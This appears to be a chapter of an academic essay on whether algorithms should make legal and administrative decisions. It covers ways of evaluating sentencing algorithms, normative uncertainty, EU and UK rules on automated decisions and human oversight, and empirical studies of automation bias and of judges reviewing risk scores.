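A supporter of technocracy could divide the work between the public, which chooses the goals, and machines, which find the best way to reach them. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, starts from three premises. The first is that we should judge policies by a society's fundamental values, and that the first job of politics is to identify those values. The second is that we should carry out the policies that best serve them. The third, which he assumes for the sake of argument, is that AI is better than people at finding such policies in some complex areas.

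Sætra asks readers to imagine that a society discovers a box. People give it goals, and in rigorous tests it makes much better policy than human experts, though nobody can work out how. Sætra would use it. He considers the objections that people need politics to flourish, that governments need participation to be legitimate, that machines can't be moral, that nobody understands them and that nobody is accountable for their decisions. His main reply is that people would still debate values, and might take part more than they do now because values are easier to discuss than the details of tax law. He cites a food-donation service that let the people involved help design the algorithm behind its deliveries. The service became more efficient, and people thought its results were fairer.

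Under Sætra's conditions, the public must control the system's basic goals, and people must supervise it, be able to intervene and have a backup if it fails. He also admits that real systems differ from the box because companies build them, usually for profit, and that putting such a system in power gives its makers some of that power.

Goals and means don't separate so neatly. Everybody might agree with a legislature that bail should protect the courts' work and respect defendants' liberty, but those goals are compatible with a threshold of 10% or 50%, and people who share the values will disagree strongly about the number. If the legislature sets the number, it is doing much of what Sætra wanted to leave to the machine; otherwise, the machine or its makers decide how much liberty to give up. Even setting traffic lights, one of his simplest examples, requires weighing drivers' time against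 casualties.

### Arguing about the rule in public

The bail threshold also suggests the best reply to the whole objection, which is that writing a rule into software forces somebody to be explicit about a trade-off that officials otherwise make privately, case by case. Human judges have thresholds too, but they don't publish them. No voter chose how lenient each judge in the New York bail study was, and a politician who disliked the differences between judges would have had trouble eliminating those differences. If a statute set the threshold at 20%, an opponent could propose 30%, and both sides could say how many more people would go free and how many more would probably miss court.

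This openness isn't automatic, as Loomis found out, and some kinds of disclosure achieve little. Pamuk argues that publishing a model's technical details mostly empowers AI experts from private companies, because they are the ones who can interpret them. Telling people what they would have to change to get a different result can even increase the state's power. If a child-protection algorithm marked a parent as dangerous, she would have little choice but to follow its suggestions, even if they made no sense to her. Similarly, listing the phrases that the State Department's tool counts as suspicious would teach students what not to write, without giving anyone a chance to object to the search.

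Pamuk would have governments justify the whole system in terms the public can understand, by explaining who benefits, who bears the burdens and how this meets standards set through politics. For a bail tool, that could be as simple as publishing the threshold and the number of people jailed under it who would probably have returned to court. Legislators could then vote on the threshold, and voters could hold them responsible for it. The chosen threshold might be harsh, as Thomsen fears sentences would be, but the public would have made that decision instead of a vendor.

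This would be harder with a language model that writes whole rulings, because it may have no threshold to publish. A legislature could approve the model's instructions, but the developer's training would still affect how it interpreted words such as "reasonable" or "exceptional". The public could learn more by seeing how the model decides many sample cases, including ones citizens disagree about, and by seeing new results whenever the vendor updates it.

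## What counts as a better decision

Anyone who claims that a machine would decide better than a judge needs a standard for telling good decisions from bad ones, and so does anyone who studies a model's sample rulings. Bail has a fairly clear standard, because a court can count missed court dates, but prison sentencing has no clear standard. Supporters and opponents of algorithms also often disagree about what to compare the machine with.

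### Today's courts or an ideal court

The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao argues that we should compare sentencing software with existing courts rather than with an ideal that no court has reached. Van Wingerden and Plesnicar (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, agree that a small improvement on current practice is worth having, but they say that nobody can recognise an improvement without knowing which ideal the courts are aiming at. They propose asking whether people or machines are better able to make a legitimate sentencing decision.

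We can't tell whether a judge or an algorithm gave the better sentence without some idea of where the just sentence lies, because a sentence can be too long or too short. If the judge gives 10 months and the algorithm gives 16, the judge is closer when the just sentence is 12 months, and the algorithm is closer when it is 14. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out, in a different debate, that we can tell which of two mountains is taller without knowing which is the tallest in the world. That seems to support Chiao, but comparing the heights of mountains doesn't involve judging whether either is too tall.

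Existing practice can become the target as well as the baseline. Poama writes in *AI-assisted Penal Sentencing* that Chiao and others want algorithms to draw judges' sentences towards what their colleagues typically give. This would not correct a typical sentence that is too harsh.

The public seems to prefer a stricter standard. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, a 2021 survey, asked people how many mistakes algorithms make in credit scoring and in predicting reoffending, and how many they would accept. Their guesses were too low, and they would accept even fewer mistakes than they had guessed. Hardly any current tool would meet that standard, but the officials it would replace might not either.

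### Measuring a sentencing algorithm

In *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, Ryberg (2024) imagines a court choosing between two sentencing algorithms that both seem to work well. He sets aside bias, secrecy and cost. The court should choose the algorithm that sentences better, but Ryberg argues that nobody can yet say which one that is. The same problem arises when the choice is between an algorithm and a human judge.

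If the court rates each algorithm by how often it gives the sentence that a judge would have given, no algorithm can score better than the judges themselves. Hospitals hope that software for reading scans will notice things that radiologists miss, and courts could likewise hope for algorithms that sentence better than judges do. If prejudice leads a judge to give eight months where she would otherwise have given six, an algorithm that gives six is better than one that gives eight, even though it matches her less closely.

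A more sensible test would be which algorithm's sentences fit the best ethical theory of punishment. Ryberg thinks this is close to a truism but of little practical use, because philosophers disagree about the best theory and none of the main theories produces precise sentences. Consequentialists, who justify punishment by its effects, would need to know whether a seventh month in prison does more good than harm, and the evidence is rarely that exact. Retributivists, who justify punishment by what offenders deserve, mostly say that worse crimes deserve harsher sentences. This ranks the sentences without fixing their length, since one month for theft, two for assault and four for rape follows the same order as one, two and four years.

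Even a court that knew the just sentence would have to decide how to count mistakes. Suppose two offenders each deserve 12 months. A judge gives one of them 6 months and the other 18, so her average error is 6 months. An algorithm gives both of them 16 months, so its average error is only 4. But both of the algorithm's sentences are too long, so the offenders serve a total of 8 undeserved months, compared with 6 under the judge.

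Suppose a judge gives one offender six months too many and another six months too few, while an algorithm gives each of them four months too many. If an undeserved month in prison is *w* times as bad as a month too few, the judge's mistakes total 6*w* + 6 and the algorithm's total 8*w*, so the algorithm does better only if *w* is less than 3. The maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer suggests a much higher figure, though it is about convictions rather than months. A defender of the algorithm could reply that it treats the two offenders alike, and that four extra months for each of them is less bad than six for one.

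The direction of a difference matters for risk scores too. In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, a pilot study, language models rated offenders medium-high to high risk in 47% of their assessments, compared with 30% for human professionals. Counting how often the two disagree can't show whether the models are too harsh or the professionals too lenient.

Many theorists who can't name the right sentence for a crime still agree that courts punish too harshly. The criminologist Andreas von Hirsch thinks prison terms should seldom exceed five years even for the most serious crimes. A court choosing between two algorithms could therefore prefer the more lenient one. Taken literally, this rule would favour an algorithm that never punished anyone, but it could be useful when both are clearly too harsh.

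Ryberg objects that each algorithm may be harsher than the other for some offenders. Suppose one gives three offenders 3, 6 and 8 months, the other gives them 4, 3 and 9, and all six sentences are too long. The second algorithm imposes one month less in total, but it treats two of the three offenders more harshly. Ryberg knows of no retributivist who has explained how to compare such patterns. He expects real choices to look like this, because few governments would consider an algorithm that followed von Hirsch's advice.

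### Averaging the experts

The philosopher Thomas Douglas has suggested a way to compare sentencing algorithms without an agreed theory of punishment. A court would ask experts with different views of punishment what the sentence should be in each of many cases, and use the mean or median answer for each case as the target. The better algorithm is the one that comes closer to these targets overall, so the method still works when each algorithm is harsher than the other in some cases. Douglas claims that this method is very likely to identify the better algorithm, but not that the average answer is the just sentence.

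Ryberg (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Assessment of Sentencing Algorithms*, likes the idea of averaging the sentences that experts recommend but raises three objections. Some experts reject prison for certain crimes, and a prison term can't be averaged with a different kind of punishment. If a consequentialist recommends one year and a retributivist recommends three, both will think two years is wrong. And since theories of punishment don't produce precise sentences, the experts will often have no figures to average.

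The objection to the two-year compromise is weaker than it looks. If the court thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, a two-year sentence is certain to be wrong by one year, while a sentence of one or three years is equally likely to be exactly right or wrong by two years. The expected error is one year in each case, but the compromise avoids the risk of a two-year error.

The choice between the mean and the median can also change which algorithm counts as better. If three experts recommend 12, 12 and 36 months, the median is 12 and the mean is 20. An algorithm that gives 14 months is closer to the median than one that gives 19, but further from the mean. To choose between the two measures, the court would have to decide how much influence the harshest expert should have.

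The lack of precise figures is a more serious problem. Experts who have to name a number may report what courts in their country usually give, which would make existing practice the standard again. *Punishment and artificial intelligence* (2025), a handbook chapter on when to replace human judges, raises the further concern that governments may make that decision on ethically arbitrary grounds if nobody does the philosophical work first.

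But human judges don't have a theory that produces precise sentences either, and they sentence people every day. If Ryberg is right, we often can't say whether an algorithm or a judge is better. Still, an algorithm that copied a court's sentences exactly, except for the two months the court added for black offenders, would be better under any plausible theory.

### When a judge doesn't know what to do

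In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) argues that uncertainty about which theory is right undermines a leading argument on each side of the debate. Cox calls this normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do that remains when all the facts are known. For example, a driverless car might predict exactly whom it will hit if it swerves, but its owner could still be unsure whether it should. (Hercules is the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imaginary judge, who always finds the right answer.)

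A person with normative uncertainty doesn't know what to ask for. This differs from disagreement, because a judge who sits alone can be uncertain. It also differs from knowing what one wants but expressing it badly to a machine, as the children do in a children's television programme that Cox describes. They tell a robot to make sure that they never have to clean their playroom again, and it puts them in the rubbish.

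Critics of machine judges often complain that a machine can't give the actual reasons for its decision. Cox replies that a conscientious human judge won't always do so either. In Cox's example, a driverless car is heading out of control towards a crowded junction. A bystander hacks into it and makes it turn, knowing that it will hit a cyclist, and the cyclist later sues her. The judge is evenly divided between two views of the law. On one view, saving many people is a complete defence. On the other, it is no defence if the rescuer used somebody's body as a mere means. On both views, the case has an obvious answer and getting it wrong would be serious.

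Cox thinks the judge can rationally flip a coin, because he has no more reason to choose one ruling than the other. But the judge can't rationally admit this in his written opinion, because both views imply that a ruling based on a coin toss is wrong. If the coin favours the bystander, he will write that she has a complete defence, even though the coin settled the case for him. Cox says much the same can happen when a judge leans towards one view, or breaks the tie by asking which party can better afford the loss.

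This is a good reason not to assume that a judge's opinion gives her real reasons, but it weakens the critics' case less than Cox suggests. The legal reasons in the opinion did play a part, since without them the judge would never have considered ruling for the bystander, whereas in Afrouzi's syntax monster the legal reasons play no part. The example also depends on both views of the law ruling out candour. A judge who believed that the parties should know how close the case was could tell them, and Cox accepts that judges sometimes do this and that it has drawbacks. The losing party might reasonably object to a judge who concealed the coin toss, just as she might to a machine that made up its reasons.

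### The trouble with picking one theory

Defenders of machines, such as Huq, say that people are entitled to a good decision rather than a human one. Cox answers that this doesn't help much when nobody is sure which decision would be better. Programmers usually have to give a machine a rule or an objective in advance. Cox thinks they make two mistakes if they choose the theory that seems most plausible and apply it to every case. The table illustrates both mistakes, and its percentages show how confident the programmers are in each theory.

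| Problem | Ruling | On the favoured theory | On the rival theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dominance** (51% against 49%) | For the plaintiff | Right | Right |
| | For the defendant | Right | Wrong |
| **Stakes** (90% against 10%) | For the plaintiff | Minor mistake | Right |
| | For the defendant | Right | Huge mistake |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every theory one takes seriously and better on at least one. In the dominance case, ruling for the plaintiff is right whichever theory is true. A machine that applies only the favoured theory rates the two rulings equally, so it may rule for the defendant and take a 49% risk of being wrong for no benefit.

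The stakes are how much it matters, under each theory, to get the case right. In the stakes case, the machine rules for the defendant, which avoids a 90% chance of a minor mistake but carries a 10% chance of a huge one. If the minor mistake counts as 1 and the huge one as 100, the expected loss is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from ruling for the plaintiff and 0.1 × 100 = 10 from ruling for the defendant. At these probabilities, ruling for the plaintiff is better whenever the huge mistake is more than nine times as bad as the minor one.

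The widow who kept her husband's pistol could be a case of this kind. A judge might be 90% sure that her circumstances are not "exceptional", but think wrongly sparing her would do little harm, while wrongly imprisoning her for five years would be terrible. A machine that always followed the more plausible reading of the statute would send her to prison. Cox suggests that when people ask a court to treat them as individuals, they may want it to notice when the facts of their case change this calculation.

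The calculation assumes that both theories measure mistakes on the same scale. Under one theory, an undeserved year in prison might be ten times as bad as an undeserved year of freedom, while under another, no amount of undeserved freedom could be as bad. Cox admits that nobody has solved this problem, which judges face as much as programmers do.

### Building the uncertainty in

Thomsen's sentencing machine might avoid both mistakes, because he wants programmers to give weight to several theories of punishment instead of choosing one. If they gave 60% of the weight to a theory that recommends 12 months and 40% to one that recommends 6, the machine could impose 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 6 = 9.6 months. A better version would also consider how bad a mistake would be according to each theory. Cox cites other researchers, including Andreia Martinho and colleagues, who think a morally uncertain machine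 is generally preferable to a morally certain one. So the argument from dominance and stakes works against a machine that follows one theory, but not against every machine.

Cox also objects that a machine usually settles too many cases at once. Drivers have a useful rule not to swerve for squirrels, but they can abandon it when a kangaroo jumps out. A machine with fixed weights will keep applying them until somebody changes them, even if a new case reveals something its programmers should have considered. Cox thinks deciding in advance suits driving, where there is no time to think, better than it suits courts, whose job includes working through hard cases. But Cox has no general method for deciding how much to settle in advance.

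Cox makes an exception for machines that don't start with a fixed objective. Computer scientists have designed systems that start with uncertainty about what a person wants, so they act cautiously and request guidance. However, a machine that relies on a judge to tell it what to do has not replaced her. Cox also suggests that language models could help judges find conflicts between their own principles. These models can discuss several theories and the stakes of each in a particular case, so programmers may not have to settle everything in advance, although a model's training still influences which theory its answers favour.

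### The perfect-machine test

We can test whether an objection applies to all machines or only to bad ones by asking whether it would still hold against a machine that was fully explained and both more accurate and less biased than the people it would replace.

The objection from bias fails this test, because the complaint that a hiring program unfairly rejects black applicants no longer applies if the program stops doing so. Cox notes that defenders of machines therefore treat the objection as a demand for a better machine.

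Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument about role reversal, that people should be judged by someone who could be in their place, applies even to a perfect machine, because a machine could never stand trial. Better engineering can't answer this objection, but that doesn't make it strong. Its supporters still have to show that having such a judge is worth the extra mistakes a human would make.

The test is harder to apply to sentencing, because "more accurate" has no clear meaning until somebody decides what the just sentence is. A critic who doubts that the programmers chose the right theory of punishment can't set that doubt aside by imagining a perfect machine, because she would have to assume that its makers had found the right theory.

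## Whether a human reviewer meets the objections

People who disagree about whether machines decide better often compromise by having the machine recommend and a person make or check the final decision. Legislators like this because it seems to combine a machine's consistency with an official's judgement. It also seems to answer most of the objections, since a person can interpret the rule, notice unusual facts the machine misses and take the blame. But many laws don't clearly distinguish a reviewer who has two minutes per file and sees only a score from one who meets the applicant and can overrule the machine, though they are very different safeguards.

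### The European right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", so companies might try to avoid it by splitting the work, with one firm calculating a score and an employee of another signing the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, reported unfavourably on her. SCHUFA wouldn't tell her how it weighted the facts because it considered the weighting a trade secret, and it said that its clients made the actual decisions.

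The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman couldn't get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one and the bank generally wouldn't know how the score worked.

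The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies whether or not anybody complains. The exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, and when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

People can't contest a result they don't understand. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, concerns a mobile phone company that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The court said whoever makes the automated decision must explain which of her data it used and how. Telling her what different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her the algorithm would not. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show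 it to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much she may see. Loomis had no comparable right when he challenged his COMPAS score.

### Looser rules and later dates

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early draft by the member states' governments that appeared to drop the change. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks will begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides agree on a new text.

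Britain has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which generally permits significant automated decisions with safeguards but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. If a British lender's software refuses Maria, the lender must tell her about the decision and let her respond, but a person has to reconsider it only if she asks. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) criticises such rights because many people don't know about them or can't afford to use them, and the harm may continue while they wait.

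The EU's AI Act instead regulates the conditions under which a reviewer works. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Where a system identifies people from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. But police, border and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can lead to detention or deportation, needn't follow this rule if it is disproportionate under the law.

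Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the article's start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and asylum. AI systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. Systems on the market before these dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

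Some courts have gone further than any of these laws. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, adopted a policy that forbids the state's district judges to use AI to reach findings, orders or judgments. A rule like this prevents judges from openly adopting a machine's answer, but it would be hard to enforce against a judge who asks a chatbot in private.

### Automatic approval and human refusal

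The EU has designed a border system in which software can approve applications but only officials can refuse them. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) is for visitors who don't need a visa, and in 2025 the EU scheduled its launch for the last quarter of 2026. Software compares each application with police and migration databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators, which combine facts such as age, nationality, place of residence and occupation. If nothing matches, the software issues the authorisation. If something does, staff at the EU's border agency check whether the match is genuine, and officials in one of the member states then make the decision. By law, those officials may not refuse anyone automatically because of a risk indicator and must assess each such case individually.

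This arrangement saves reviewers' time for the people who most need it, and software alone never stops anyone from travelling to Europe. If a million people apply and the software clears 96% of them, officials have 40,000 applications left to review. At 15 minutes for a proper review, that takes 10,000 hours, compared with 250,000 hours for all the applications.

But an official who opens a flagged file knows the software found something suspicious, as British caseworkers did when the streaming tool marked an application red. If the risk indicators unfairly single out one nationality, people of that nationality will face more delays and questions than other travellers, and probably more refusals, even though a person makes every adverse decision. Officials also never see the applications that the software wrongly approved.

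### Automation bias

A reviewer who trusts the machine too much offers little protection. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. A border guard might wave a traveller through because no alarm sounded, or detain her because of an alarm that her documents plainly contradict. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, in which police officers judged the computer's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Automation bias persists even after people have been trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output. Making reviewers aware of the bias, as Article 14 requires, is therefore unlikely to be enough.

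Green examined 41 laws, policies and official documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must have the authority to disagree, must understand how the algorithm works, and must consider all the relevant information instead of relying on the algorithm.

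Green argues that these conditions are either unhelpful or very hard to meet. Many officials already have the authority to disagree and use it badly, as the studies of hiring and bail found. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more, even a wrong one. When judges, law students and other volunteers saw a risk score in simulated cases, they gave more weight to risk and less to other factors, often without realising it.

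Organisations often buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green thinks catching those mistakes is harder than making the prediction oneself. Officials who only check the algorithm's predictions may also lose the skills they need to check them.

A very low rate of disagreement between reviewers and a machine is a poor test of whether decisions are really automated, though some regulators suggest using it. Suppose a machine is right in 95 of 100 cases. A reviewer who reverses only the five mistakes raises accuracy to 100%, while one who reverses five correct decisions lowers it to 90%, yet both agree with the machine 95% of the time. An organisation could tell them apart by mixing in old cases in which it knows the machine was wrong and counting how many of those errors each reviewer catches.

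### Judges who go their own way

In courts, automation bias seems to be less of a problem than too little reliance on algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely too much on risk scores, but they did find several studies in which judges often overrode the scores.

In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of non-violent crimes, to keep the least dangerous out of prison. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the score led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low scores. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges used the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac estimated, more tentatively, that if judges had always followed the recommendations to spare people prison, fewer people would have gone to prison and slightly more would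 have reoffended.

Part of the explanation is that Virginia's judges were lenient to young offenders, who are more likely than older ones to reoffend. Under the score, youth counts in favour of prison, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy because young people seem less to blame. This leniency is better described as a moral judgement that the score left out and human review preserved, though a study that measures only reoffending will count it as a mistake. The judges also gave black offenders longer sentences than the recommendations implied, which is harder to defend.

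A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail, and made release without a cash payment the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could still override the default and require cash bail. The economist Alex Albright found that they did so more often for black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same moderate score. The racial gap in bail widened, partly because judges in whiter counties changed their habits more than other judges did.

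The best evidence on courts comes from a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature. Across 1,891 cases, the trial randomised whether the judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation. The researchers also calculated the recommendation for the cases where the judge didn't see it, to measure how often the judge's decision matched it anyway.

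| | Judge didn't see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |

Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the 75.5% might have concluded that the judge was deferring to the PSA, when most of the agreement would have occurred without it. (The figure of 70% that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give for cases in which the judge saw the PSA is closer to the rate for the other cases.)

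Measuring mistakes was harder because of the selective labels problem, as in the New York study. But the two groups were formed at random, so about the same share of each would have behaved well if released on a signature. If one group had more people who were released on a signature and then behaved well, it must have had fewer who got cash bail needlessly. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore compare the groups' mistakes without guessing how anyone would have behaved. Judges made mistakes at the same overall rate whether or not they saw the PSA.

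Following the PSA in every case would have made the decisions worse, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who would have behaved well. A large language model also did worse than the judge. This is good evidence for keeping a human decision-maker in Dane County, and it conflicts with the simulated results from New York. However, the PSA uses only nine factors, and its recommendation depends partly on how much risk a county will tolerate. A more lenient threshold might have done better.

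An early analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), suggested that the PSA might prevent needlessly harsh decisions about women while leading to stricter decisions about high-risk men. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the trial's analyses found no significant effect on mistakes when broken down by sex or race.

Less rigorous studies are more encouraging. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, in which risk tools were associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the trial deserves more weight.

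### When a person and a machine do worse together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). People working with AI did considerably better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, beating the people by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54 standard deviations. Presumably someone who is good at a task can also tell when the AI's advice is bad. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so a reviewer would probably make the results worse on more tasks now.

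Very few of these experiments divided the task between the person and the machine in advance, as ETIAS does, so the findings apply mainly to cases where a person sees the machine's answer and decides whether to accept it.

Reviewers can do well if they have their own information. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a score that estimates a child's risk. A technical fault produced wrong scores for a while. A 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had something to compare the score with.

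A reviewer's discretion also depends on the organisation around them. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, studied a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest for eight months, attending 55 meetings and conducting 20 interviews. They concluded that algorithms can support caseworkers' discretion if the agency's procedures also support it, but that relying too much on algorithms to serve those procedures can undermine that discretion.

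### Objections that review can answer

Human review is a good answer to the objection from interpretation. If a machine recommends five years in prison for the widow with the pistol, a judge who reads the whole file can find that her circumstances are exceptional. The judge needs enough time to read it and the authority to depart from the recommendation. It would also help if agreeing took as much effort as disagreeing, because a tired judge will tend to accept the recommendation if accepting takes one click and departing from it requires a written justification.

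A reviewer can meet the objection from intuition only if he knows something that the machine doesn't, as the staff in Allegheny County did. A caseworker who reads only a machine's summary of Amina's asylum interview has no such knowledge. He needs to read the transcript or, better, talk to her. An official who has to check 200 refusals in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which isn't enough time to do either.

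The same conversation would answer the part of the objection from empathy that concerns understanding. Mercy requires only that somebody has the power to shorten a sentence, as Virginia's judges did for young offenders. Susienka's demand that a judge feel the weight of a sentence and endorse it as her own is harder to satisfy. A judge who approves a machine's sentence because it looks reasonable has hardly done that. She comes closer if she decides on a sentence before seeing the machine's. Green notes that asking people for a preliminary decision can also improve how well they use an algorithm's advice, though it loses much of the time the algorithm was supposed to save.

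### Objections that review answers only in appearance

A reviewer who handles one case at a time can't see most algorithmic bias. Suppose a judge demands cash bail from 40 of 100 black defendants and 30 of 100 white defendants with the same score. Each file may contain a plausible reason, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares all 200 files. An audit can find the pattern, whether it comes from the algorithm or the judge. Kentucky's experience suggests that reviewers can add bias as well as remove it.

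Human review does little about conformity, because applicants still have to get past the program, and in experiments by Goergen and colleagues the promise of a human final decision only partly stopped people from adjusting to an AI. Review does equally little for pluralism if every employer uses the same program to make its shortlist, because applicants the program rejects never reach the reviewers who might have disagreed with it. Employers could preserve some variety by having recruiters read a random sample of the rejected applications without seeing the scores.

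A reviewer gives victims somebody to blame, but often the wrong person. Green describes a black man whom Detroit's police arrested because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who called their investigation sloppy. The department disciplined a detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the officers hadn't chosen it. They deserved some blame for trusting the match, but human review also gave an excuse to the people who bought and sold the system.

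Officials can also use a reviewer to deflect criticism of the system. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers get. When people criticised the algorithm, the service called it merely a second opinion. Green points out that the court in *Loomis* told judges to benefit from risk scores but upheld the sentence because the score had not affected it.

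The objection from technocracy is largely about who sets the threshold, and a reviewer doesn't set it. She can spare some of the people whom a harsh threshold would jail, but voters still have no say in what the threshold is. A reviewer could, however, act like the officials in Livermore's argument who resist bad orders, by refusing to approve the State Department's visa revocations. This would slow the department down only if enough reviewers refused and their managers couldn't replace them with more compliant ones.

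Green would therefore move most of the scrutiny from the individual case to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, a government agency would have to justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. These requirements are sensible, and they would have exposed Robodebt's income averaging before the government sent any letters.

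But Green's evidence also supports removing the reviewers instead of the algorithm, a conclusion he rejects. If reviewers make an accurate algorithm less accurate, the agency could improve its decisions by removing them. Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision would allow this, and it may be the better choice for a routine loan, as long as Maria can get a false record corrected. Some reasons for having a person decide a prison sentence don't depend on accuracy, but they apply only if that person really makes the decision.
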